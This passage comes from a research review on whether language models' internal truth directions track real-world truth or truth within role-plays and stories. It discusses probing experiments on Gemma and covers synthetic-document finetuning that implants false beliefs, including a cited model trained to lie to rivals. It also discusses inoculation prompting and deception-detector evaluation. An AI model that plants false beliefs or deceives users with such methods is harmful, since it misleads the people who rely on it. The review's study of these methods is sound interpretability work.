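An answer's score is its position along the direction. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin, and it would subtract 5 if the scores were swapped. A negative margin therefore means the wrong answers score higher overall, though a few large reversals could outweigh many questions on which the right answer scores slightly higher.

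In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day, a children's game, and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In two example exchanges, the assistant said that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out facts dropped after the user's announcement and became negative over the next few turns. A direction for ethical judgments reversed too. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

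A direction that reverses in the opposite-day game may have represented the answer the assistant is supposed to give, rather than truth, because post-training encourages factual answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction to generic questions both with and without the game, labelling the answers that are true in the real world as factual in both settings. The refitted direction still favoured those answers during the game.

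### Conversations in which the model plays a part

The researchers next replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. The first, from an earlier study, was about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the second, the chatbot begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers replaced names in the first conversation with Gemma's own, because the original names could have revealed that Gemma had not taken part.

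In both cases, the refitted direction still separated factual from nonfactual answers to generic questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. After the conversation about consciousness, for example, it favoured "Yes" as the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The direction fitted without opposite day gave similar results. The reversals began about a third of the way through the model, where factual answers first became easy to separate, and held throughout the later layers.

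Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

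Guessing would get about half of a balanced set right, so a score of 0% can't come from confusion, and Gemma must have answered the chakra questions consistently from within the role. The role also affected results on questions about the model itself, such as whether it is a large language model, but barely affected those on general facts. The results on consciousness are harder to interpret because the right answers are more disputable, which is partly why the researchers added the chakra conversation.

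Who had written the conversation made little difference. The direction reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies.

In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The readings moved back and forth with the side Gemma was playing, even though both sides' claims stayed in the context. The presence of a claim alone can't explain these shifts, but an effect of the most recent message might.

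The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and the assistant criticizes its own earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered substantially but did not rise above chance. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly fell, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role Gemma is playing at the moment rather than a deeper change in what it knows.

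A role can also change the effect of steering a model. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations at the token just before the answer that predicts whether the answer is yes. Pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more inclined to say yes without other context, but more inclined to say no to chakra questions after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the push again made Gemma more inclined to say yes. These activations come from a different point in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the truth direction causes Gemma's answers.

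### Stories presented as stories

In the story tests, the user asked for science fiction, the assistant wrote it, and the questions followed. One story was about the society inside the sun, and the other was about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. The readings hardly changed after the sun story. They changed somewhat more after the story about the conscious model, but much less than after the conversations.

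Speaking in a role shifted the direction, while a story labelled as fiction hardly did. If false statements in the context were enough to shift it, the sun story should also have had a large effect, since its prompt asked for ten pages.

The comparison uses two stories and a handful of conversations, which differ in more ways than their format. Gemma initially got only 77.8% of the chakra questions right, so its readings on them may have been easier to shift than those on the sun. Each story also fills a single reply, while the conversations run over several turns. The fairest comparison is between the consciousness conversation and the story about a conscious model, because they share a topic, and the story still had much less effect. A stricter test would present the same events as a story about a sun-dweller and as a conversation in which the assistant speaks as that character, with identical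 questions after each.

### What the direction might be tracking

In the conversations, the probe's readings changed roughly as Gemma's answers did, so the probe might only be detecting what the assistant would say. That would explain why the original direction reversed on opposite day, but not why the refitted direction continued to match the facts during the game while the answers reversed.

The refitted direction may instead track what the current speaker believes. Somebody playing opposite day still believes that the sun is larger than the Earth, but the chatbot in the chakra conversation speaks as if it means what it says. The table shows which answer each property would favour, assuming that Gemma goes back to speaking as an ordinary assistant once a story is over.

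| Setting | Truth in the world | What the assistant would say | What the speaker holds true | Refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | factual | factual | factual | factual |
| Opposite day | factual | reversed | factual | factual |
| Chakra questions after the chakra conversation | factual | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| Questions about the sun after the sun story | factual | factual | factual | factual |

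The speaker's view is the only property that matches the direction in every row. But the opposite-day result depends on labels the researchers chose, so that row isn't an independent test, and the other rows are too little evidence for such a specific claim.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this ambiguity arises. The prompt in a game states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted to those exchanges could be detecting either. Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted only to exchanges with allies then scored 0.006 on exchanges with rivals, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted to both kinds of exchange scored 1, so the true value was still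 readable, although this probe also had about twice as many examples to learn from.

Opposite day separates the truth from the assistant's answer, but the truth still matches the speaker's view in both of the settings that Lampinen and colleagues used for fitting. A direction fitted to several role-plays, with labels for real-world truth, might still track the truth in a new one. If it did, the reversals would show that the researchers had picked an unreliable direction, not that Gemma had stopped representing the facts.

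Evidence from the same Gemma 3 27B model complicates the idea that the refitted direction follows the speaker. Von Klinski and colleagues invented characters with private false beliefs, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions allow the reply to agree or disagree with her. A probe fitted to ordinary facts scored 0, meaning it ranked the answer the character believed above the right one every time. Their improved probe, fitted partly to examples with an instruction to answer wrongly, scored 0.999. Lampinen and colleagues used opposite day in much the same way in their refitting. This kind of refitting can evidently stop a probe from following a character's belief, at least when the belief appears in a short instruction.

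### Why named characters have less effect

Von Klinski and colleagues' improved probe also worked when Gemma 3 27B played a character, ranking factual answers above in-character ones with an average AUROC of 0.900 across 15 characters. The ranking did not come close to reversing for the two characters most similar to the chakra conversation, an astrologer (0.999) and a life coach who teaches that thoughts shape reality (0.843).

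Von Klinski and colleagues named the character in a brief instruction, asked a single question and read the activations at the end of a full-sentence answer, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations and read the activations at a bare "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues note that models often drift into false personas over long conversations, which their tests don't cover.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* likewise found only small changes. In its main tests, Llama-3.3-70B played ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. The researchers compared falsehoods that a character would have believed with other falsehoods on similar topics. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible ether carries light.

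A detailed prompt got the model to identify itself as the character in every test. For all 15 characters, the prompt also raised the truth scores of period beliefs relative to other falsehoods, but the two kinds of falsehood still scored close together, and the period beliefs stayed on the false side. Up to 32 biographical questions and answers that hinted at the character without naming it had a smaller effect. Further training on 300 in-character answers raised the period beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12.

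These statements appeared in the user's turn, so the character wasn't asserting them. The results changed little when the researchers scored the statements as the assistant's own, which suggests that their placement doesn't explain the small effects.

The name may matter more. "You are Charles Darwin" marks what follows as a performance, as a request for a story does, and attributes the false beliefs to someone other than the assistant. Nothing in the chakra conversation separates the self-declared god from the assistant. The debate about consciousness also fits this idea, because both speakers were language models talking about themselves. Nobody can tell from these studies alone whether the name matters more, since they also differ in length, topic and model.

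In the same study, a second probe distinguished period beliefs from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, but this does not by itself show that the two probes track different things, since Ying and colleagues showed that probes at right angles can still classify statements alike. Better evidence is that the truth probe gave the two kinds of falsehood similar average scores, −1.10 and −0.97, against +0.41 for true statements that the characters would have accepted. Even so, these results do not establish that the second probe marks in-frame truth. It may only have learned to tell abandoned theories from made-up claims, which would not require a representation of the character's point of view.

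*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a persona makes a model lie, changes its beliefs, or just has it play a part without real intent. It proposes studying a belief that stays stable across contexts alongside one that doesn't. Gemma's readings on general facts and on chakras, taken from the same conversation, are close to such a pair.

### The question is part of the context

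As in the behavioural tests, the question may lead the model to answer outside the fiction. An assistant that has just told the sun story would probably take "Does anybody live inside the sun?" as a question about the real sun, so the unchanged readings might show only that Gemma was no longer answering within the story. The prompt for the sun story also specified a society that nobody on Earth knows about, so even within the story, an astronomer on Earth would say that the sun is uninhabited.

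Asking a model to judge a statement can change its truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes fitted to bare statements with probes fitted to the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were almost at right angles for simple facts about cities. Rewording the question changed the direction little, so the difference seems to come from the request to judge rather than from particular words.

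The angles could exaggerate the difference here too, but the probes' performance also changed. Probes fitted to bare statements about cities did much worse at some layers when the question came before the statements. In some cases the question helped. A probe fitted to sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities without the question, but its average AUROC was 0.96 when the question was included. The four models in the study were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

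Lampinen and colleagues asked a question in every condition, so the presence of a question alone can't explain why roles and stories differed. The difference might come from what the question means in each context. After a finished story, it suggests that the user wants ordinary help again, whereas in a role-play it is the next line. The researchers acknowledge that asking a question may change the role Gemma is playing.

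A more informative test would continue the story, have its narrator say that people live inside the sun, and take the reading there. Adding "in the story" to the question would be less useful. Lewis's analysis implies that "in the story, people live inside the sun" is true in the real world, so a direction that tracks real-world truth should favour it, as should one that tracks truth in the story.

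### Facts that exist only in the prompt

If a model has separate directions for world truth and in-frame truth, it should distinguish what the context states from what it learned in training. Bao and colleagues make this distinction when they test truth probes on answers taken from a supplied passage. An answer that follows a false passage is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world, so faithfulness and truth need separate labels.

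The access flag in Jayabahu's game is a fact of the first kind, since the model could not have learned from training text whether it was 0 or 1. A probe still recovered the value perfectly, even while the model was lying about it. But the prompt states the value, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it rather than a judgment that it was true. A story usually requires the model to do more than copy, as in the example about the liver of somebody inside the sun.

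*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that traced how facts from a model's memory and facts from the prompt travel through the model. The two kinds mostly used different attention circuits, and their signals coexisted without one directly suppressing the other. This makes it plausible that a model could represent both the real facts about the sun and a story's version of them at once. But a signal for a fact's source doesn't show whether the fact is true, since a prompt can contain true statements and a model's memory can contain false ones.

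### Fiction in training as a possible cause

These experiments change a trained model's input, so they can show that its readings depend on context, but not that novels or role-play in the training text caused this dependence. Von Klinski and colleagues do suggest a link, though. Their probe scored lowest on fictional characters, and they think this may be because models mix facts about the real world with facts about fictional worlds that the training text describes at length.

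The individual scores fit this suggestion only loosely. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe scored 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard and 0.820 for the Star Trek citizen. But it scored 0.975 for the patriot from *Black Panther*, well above the 0.854 for the flat-earther, who isn't from a novel or film. Counting how often each world appears in the training text would test the suggestion properly.

Lampinen and colleagues found somewhat weaker reversals in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model than in the 27-billion one, and little reliable change in the 4-billion one. Larger models may have learned more about how characters behave, but they are also better at using long contexts in general, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

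Post-training is another possible explanation. Schouten and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with and without instruction tuning, a form of post-training. In the later layers of the tuned version, the readings depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect, and less on the model's own assessment. Gemma 3 27B is also instruction-tuned, so some of its tendency to go along with a conversation may come from being trained as an assistant.

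## Training experiments with text marked as false or as pretence

Researchers can test what a model learns from text marked as false or as pretence by training it on such text and seeing what changes. Labelling a document false does surprisingly little to stop a model from learning the document's claims. Training a model to pretend that the claims are true can stop it from learning them, but so far this has worked fully only in conversations.

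### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in language models. In most experiments, they implanted one claim at a time in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used synthetic document finetuning, further training on machine-generated documents that are all written as if a chosen claim were true. For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook pages. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made the trained model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

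The claims came in four grades of plausibility. The most plausible were about events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The next most plausible were false claims about earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. "Subtle" claims were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

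Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to see whether a model believed a claim it had been trained on. First, they checked whether the model used the claim in tasks where it mattered only indirectly. After training a model on documents about baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. Second, they challenged the claim, for instance by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim over several turns. Third, they fitted probes to the model's activations.

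The implanted claims mostly passed the first two tests, except for the egregious ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that relied on it.

A truth probe fitted to general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The results were similar when the researchers gave the original model a persuasive system prompt (text placed before a conversation) instead of training it, although the prompted models often dropped the claim under pressure. So the probe can classify a claim as true whether the claim lasts or depends on the prompt. A direction for truth in the current frame would produce this result.

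In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and searched for any direction that separated the false ones from true statements. They found one that worked for most claims, but it failed on the claims about recent events and on three of the five about earlier events. When they broke such a direction into more interpretable features, some features on the "false" side responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as "what if" questions that defy physics. A model might therefore store implausible claims somewhat as it represents suppositions. But other features responded to whether something was normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web pages do, so the direction may have picked up the documents' style.

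### Warnings that a document is false

The documents in these experiments looked like factual writing. Slocum and colleagues next began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they called each text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". In a third, they combined the first warning with a summary of the claims and an explanation of which parts were false.

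The warnings lowered models' belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference to their belief in other claims. Yet when the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warnings and recognized the documents as false. Evidently, models can fail to use a warning when they are trained on a text even if they can use it when reading that text.

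Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same failure in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. He put strongly worded warnings before and after each document and measured how often the trained model's answers treated the content as false. Two of his four tests used about 10,000 documents each. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist in Portland. The other two tests used short training runs on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects.

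| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without warnings, edited updates | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The low figures for invented people partly reflect the scoring. Penman counted a model as having accepted the claim if it made up opening hours for the dentist's practice. But someone can say that Holmes lived in Baker Street without mistaking him for a real person, and the model's answer could likewise be true within the documents. The Sheeran result is more worrying because it concerns a real person and a real race.

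Warnings may fail because information about how a text is framed improves predictions only when different framings lead to different continuations. In these experiments, the documents about the claim all carry the same warning and agree with each other, and hardly any text in the training mixture gives the true version. The model can lower its loss by learning the claim, and lowers it almost no further by learning to use the claim only after a warning. Penman tentatively suggests that a warning may also have little influence because it is much shorter than the document.

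The last row of his table shows that a model can learn the content and its status as fiction together. Penman trained a small network to edit the weight changes from finetuning, so that the finetuned model would answer like a copy of itself that had been told the content was fictional. The edits also worked on documents that he hadn't used to train the network, and the model's knowledge of related real facts hardly changed.

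In a variant, the model learned that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had planted the documents as a test. It mentioned this mostly when a question was about whether the content was real, and never in answer to neutral questions. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore store a frame along with a set of claims and recall it when it is relevant. Ordinary finetuning on labelled documents doesn't seem to teach a model to do this. Penman measured only answers, so his model may not have a separate direction for what is true within the frame.

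### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one way to train on false claims without implanting them. They replaced the documents with synthetic conversations in which the assistant repeated the claims. They began each conversation with a system prompt containing the full false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible claims.

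They also put an instruction to pretend, along with a summary of the claims, at the top of ordinary synthetic documents. This prefix stopped the model from accepting egregious claims. On the hardest test, which presents the true and false accounts in full and asks which is right, it substantially lowered belief in the other claims but did not eliminate it.

| Training text | Addition | States the claims | Asks the model to pretend | Result |
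|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Short warning | no | no | only egregious claims weakened |
| Documents | Warning and summary | yes | no | only egregious claims weakened |
| Documents | Summary and instruction | yes | yes | egregious claims blocked, others weakened |
| Conversations | Short warning | no | no | only egregious claims weakened |
| Conversations | Full account and instruction | yes | yes | all claims blocked |

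A short warning worked no better in a conversation than in a document, so the conversation format isn't enough by itself. It would be useful to test two combinations the experiments left out, conversations that state the claims without asking the model to pretend and conversations that ask it to pretend without stating the claims.

### Where the pretended claims go

Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction makes the model play a role, and that training then changes how it plays that role rather than how it answers as itself. If so, the model has learned the claims but uses them only when it pretends.

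A simpler explanation is that the model can copy the claim from the prompt, so it has little to learn and doesn't need to store the claim. Suppose the next token is "450". If the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 10 bits and training will raise the probability sharply. If the prompt has just stated that cakes bake at 450°F, the model may already give the token a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.07 bits. Training adjusts the token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the adjustment is about twenty times smaller in the second case.

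The document results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Warnings that summarized the claims should also have left less to learn, but models still came to accept the plausible claims. Adding an instruction to pretend made a difference even though the claims were stated in both cases, which is evidence that the instruction itself matters. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the summary may have left out many details from the documents. Also, if the model was trained to predict the summary, it could have learned the claims from that.

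The document results also fit the role explanation poorly, because the instruction was present but only partly worked. To explain this, Slocum and colleagues have to add that a model takes on a role more readily in conversation than when it is learning to predict a document. That is plausible for a model trained as an assistant, since a document has no assistant for it to play. But a novel has no assistant either, so the successful condition, conversation, is the one least like fiction in pretraining.

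The simpler explanation can be improved by assuming that what matters is how strongly the prompt already leads the model to give the false answer, rather than whether the prompt contains the claim. A system prompt that asks for pretence has a strong effect. Slocum and colleagues found that the original model, given such a prompt and no training, readily gave the false answers to direct questions. An instruction at the top of a news article probably has a weaker effect, and a warning a weaker one still. This version of the explanation fits all five rows of the table, as does the role explanation with its added assumption.

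Work on inoculation prompting supports parts of both. This method limits what a model learns from bad examples by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) proposes that a prompt works better the more strongly it produces the behaviour by itself. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the earlier paper's experiments did show this correlation. It also reports that many such prompts failed to bring out harmful behaviour, and that asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. These findings fit the idea that a good prompt leaves the model little to learn from the bad examples.

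But models sometimes learn the unwanted behaviour anyway. A second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, whose subtitle begins "Eliciting traits from LLMs", describes models trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the prompt behaved normally afterwards, but the bad behaviour returned when the researchers told them "You are evil". The effect of that prompt is hard to interpret because it is itself a request for bad behaviour. However, prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", also brought the behaviour back. The models had apparently learned the behaviour and linked it to prompts that resembled those used in training.

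To test whether a model trained on pretence has learned the false claims, researchers could ask it to pretend again without telling it what to pretend. If it recommends baking a cake at 450°F, it has stored the claim and uses it only in the role. If it recommends 350°F, it probably copied the claim from the prompt throughout training. The loss at the start of training would also help distinguish these explanations, because if the model was copying, the loss would already be low on the words that express the claims.

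Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model finetuned on documents without warnings was only pretending. They compared it with the original model, prompted to pretend, in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. The prompted model gave the false answer much less often than the finetuned model on subtle claims and on claims about earlier events, so the finetuned model doesn't behave like one pretending on request. However, the prompt called the claim false, which gave the prompted model a hint about which answer to avoid that the finetuned model didn't have. The comparison also leaves out the model trained on conversations that included the instruction to pretend, so it doesn't show what that model learned.

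### Learning which sources to trust

If a model learned that stories are a poor guide to the world, it could learn less about the world from the next story. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested something similar with artificial data in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions of the strings and, in separate texts, on questions and answers about them.

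Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, and those with the second never did. In a second round of training, the model processed new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. These new definitions were all correct, but the model later did better on questions about strings that had been defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. Since the tags had no meaning at first, the model must have learned from the first round which one to rely on.

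The researchers also checked whether the model had stored a record of the tag, using a linear probe on its activations during a question to identify which tag had appeared with the string. The probe failed when the definitions had the usual word order, but worked when the string came before the tag. In the main experiment, then, the tag seems to have affected how much of a definition the model learned, and the model probably wasn't looking up a label such as "unreliable" when it answered.

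Learning less from unreliable sources can explain at most part of how language models keep fiction from distorting their knowledge of the world. If models treated fiction as an unreliable source, they could protect that knowledge without marking what is true within a story. But they would also learn little about the stories, and they know a great deal about Sherlock Holmes.

The effect may also be weak in realistic text. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to name well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no difference to how well models learned the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic. Their model had not previously been trained on text in which particular institutions proved wrong, so the finding about institutions doesn't contradict the earlier result.

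Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that putting a fixed string before useful documents during pretraining improved a model's answers about those documents. In that study, usefulness depended on how often documents covered a subject, not on whether they were true. Still, the result suggests that developers could tag novels the same way and test whether the tag changes what a model learns from them.

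### Invented events and novels

Fiction usually isn't labelled as false. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, avoiding science fiction and fantasy, and write about them in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. They then continued training several Llama and Gemma base models on ordinary web text mixed with these documents, which made up 5% of the samples.

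The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the invented events, which GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. Larger models improved more. But scores rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what GPT-4o's inventions tend to be like, or from overlap between them. The models got slightly worse at predicting answers to real trivia questions, but the decline was similar when the researchers trained on web text alone, so the invented material did no obvious extra harm.

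This shows that models can learn made-up facts from a small share of their training text, at least partly as facts about particular events. It doesn't show whether the models treat those events as real, because nobody asked them. The documents also contained little to suggest that the events were made up. The events didn't contradict known facts, so they aren't conflict cases, such as people living inside the sun.

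Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, made the most direct comparison between training with and without novels. They trained two versions of BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. One version learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, mostly popular genres such as romance and fantasy. All other settings were the same.

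On new Wikipedia articles, the version trained without novels predicted 65% of missing words correctly, and the version trained on novels predicted 63%. On new novels, the figures were 54% and 66% respectively. Training on novels still improved predictions of certain words in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "could" and "would", as well as words used in dialogue such as "asks". It worsened predictions of some personal names. Roland and So had each version generate 50 sentences. About half of those from the version trained on novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. The version trained without novels mostly wrote about subjects such as elections, animals and pop charts.

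Words such as "could" and "would" are useful for suppositions, and "know" and "want" for describing what characters think, so novels may help a model to follow a frame. But predicting "would" correctly doesn't require determining whether the sentence is true, and Roland and So did not test the models' knowledge of facts or fit truth probes. If novels had made a model less accurate about the world, the cause could have been the missing 500 million words of Wikipedia. Their design would suit a study of truth if both models were trained on the same amount of factual text and the second model's extra text was something other than novels.

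### One repeated claim and millions of stories

Finetuning on labelled falsehoods is a poor imitation of learning from fiction because it repeats a single claim far more often. Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500 tokens, so a model processed some 20 million tokens about one claim. That is roughly 160 novels with the same premise, at the length assumed earlier for novels in a web corpus. Models usually started to accept a claim after 1 to 5 million tokens, or between 8 and 40 novels. Hardly any invented facts appear in that much text, and the famous ones that do also appear in reviews and encyclopedias that treat them as fiction.

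Pretraining data also includes factual text that contradicts most of what stories change. A model that applied the sun story to astronomy would predict thousands of other pages badly, so training pushes it to keep the two apart. Finetuning on one claim removes most of that pressure. Dialogue, viewpoint and plot also mark real stories as fiction throughout, while the synthetic documents looked like journalism or research with a warning attached. Both differences suggest that models should handle the frame better in pretraining than in these experiments.

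Slocum and colleagues and Penman also started from a different point, using models that developers had already trained as assistants and that had presumably already learned whatever they would learn from novels. Their experiments can show how such a model treats a new false claim, but not how it first learned to distinguish fiction from fact.

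## Which truth label-free methods find

When researchers fit a probe to labelled statements, the labels determine which kind of truth it learns. A label-free method uses only the logical structure of truth, and truth in a story has almost the same structure as truth in the world. In experiments, these methods tend to find whichever suitable property is strongest in the activations, which is often not the right answer. Nobody seems to have published a test in which the competing property was truth in a story, so the evidence comes from tests with other competing properties, such as a character's opinion.

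### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method, Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses contrast pairs, each made of one question answered "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. A direction that marked only the final "Yes" or "No" would separate every pair perfectly. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" text. This normalization removes any difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts that is the same for every question.

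The search then fits a probe that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Write p(yes) and p(no) for the numbers it gives the two halves of a pair. The search makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second measures confidence. Without it, a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a perfect score.

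The loss is zero for a probe that gives every true answer 1 and every false answer 0, but also for one that does the reverse, so it doesn't determine which output means "true". Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and reported the better result. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle the question without labels, presumably because such a statement is true less often than its parts. That also holds inside a story, so it wouldn't help distinguish truth in the story from truth in the real world.

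On ten datasets, CCS got 71.2% of answers right on average across five models. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Two of the datasets asked for the sensible continuation of a short story, and directions found on one task mostly worked on the others. So the method found something that covers what fits a story as well as ordinary facts. But the stories were about everyday life, and the tests didn't include cases where what fits the story conflicts with what is true in the world.

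### Truth in a story passes the same test

When the question "Do people live inside the sun?" follows the sun story, a probe for in-frame truth assigns 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", while a probe for world truth assigns the reverse. Both probes have zero loss on this question and on every other question that the story settles.

Lewis's examples show that the two kinds of truth differ when a story leaves a question open, such as whether the sun has an even number of inhabitants, or contradicts itself, as the Holmes stories do about Watson's wound.

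| What the probe reports | p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story settles the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither answer is true in the story | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both answers are true in the story | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same middling number for both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The last row shows the lowest loss a probe can reach while treating the two answers alike. A probe for world truth doesn't have to treat the two answers about the inhabitants alike, because the real number of inhabitants is zero, which is even.

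Enough open questions could therefore shift the search towards world truth, but the effect is small. If one question in ten is open, the average loss of a story-truth probe rises by only about 0.02. The search could avoid even this increase by finding a direction that follows the story where the story gives an answer and something else where it doesn't. World truth also has open questions, since no model has learned every fact.

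In a related test, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct label. Ideally, the opinions would get middling scores, but every label-free method gave them scores nearly as confident as those for the maths. The mixture was artificial, and some methods partly separated the maths from the opinions rather than true from false. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect these methods to treat a story's open questions differently from its settled ones.

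### Any yes-or-no property can reach the minimum

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends far beyond stories. For any property h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, a probe can have p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. One of h and 1 − h is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, whether h stands for truth in the world, truth in a story, or the question having an even number of letters.

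Real probes are never perfect, so they proved a second theorem for probes with any loss. Start with an existing probe and choose any other way of sorting the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replace p with 1 − p for both halves of the pair. The consistency error, p(yes) + p(no) − 1, only changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term needs a small correction first, because the original version checks for numbers near 0 but ignores numbers near 1. With the correction, it becomes

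min{p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes), 1 − p(no)}²

and the swap leaves it unchanged. If a probe for world truth has a loss of 0.03, reversing its output on the conflict cases gives a probe for truth in the story with a loss of exactly 0.03.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a search will find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can only use properties that the activations represent linearly. With a few hundred questions and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe could fit almost any way of sorting the training questions, but one that sorted them by letter count would probably fail on new questions. A search is more likely to find a probe for what is true in a story, because predicting what comes next requires that information.

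### A worked example of salience

Since the loss doesn't favour either kind of truth, the outcome may depend on salience. This is easiest to see in a simpler method from Burns and colleagues, which averaged 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS. For each question, it subtracts the normalized "No" activations from the normalized "Yes" activations, then finds the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) includes a short proof that this needs no labels, because swapping the two halves of a pair only reverses the sign of its difference and doesn't change how much the differences vary in each direction.

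Suppose that the difference for each question is

a·w·u + b·f·v

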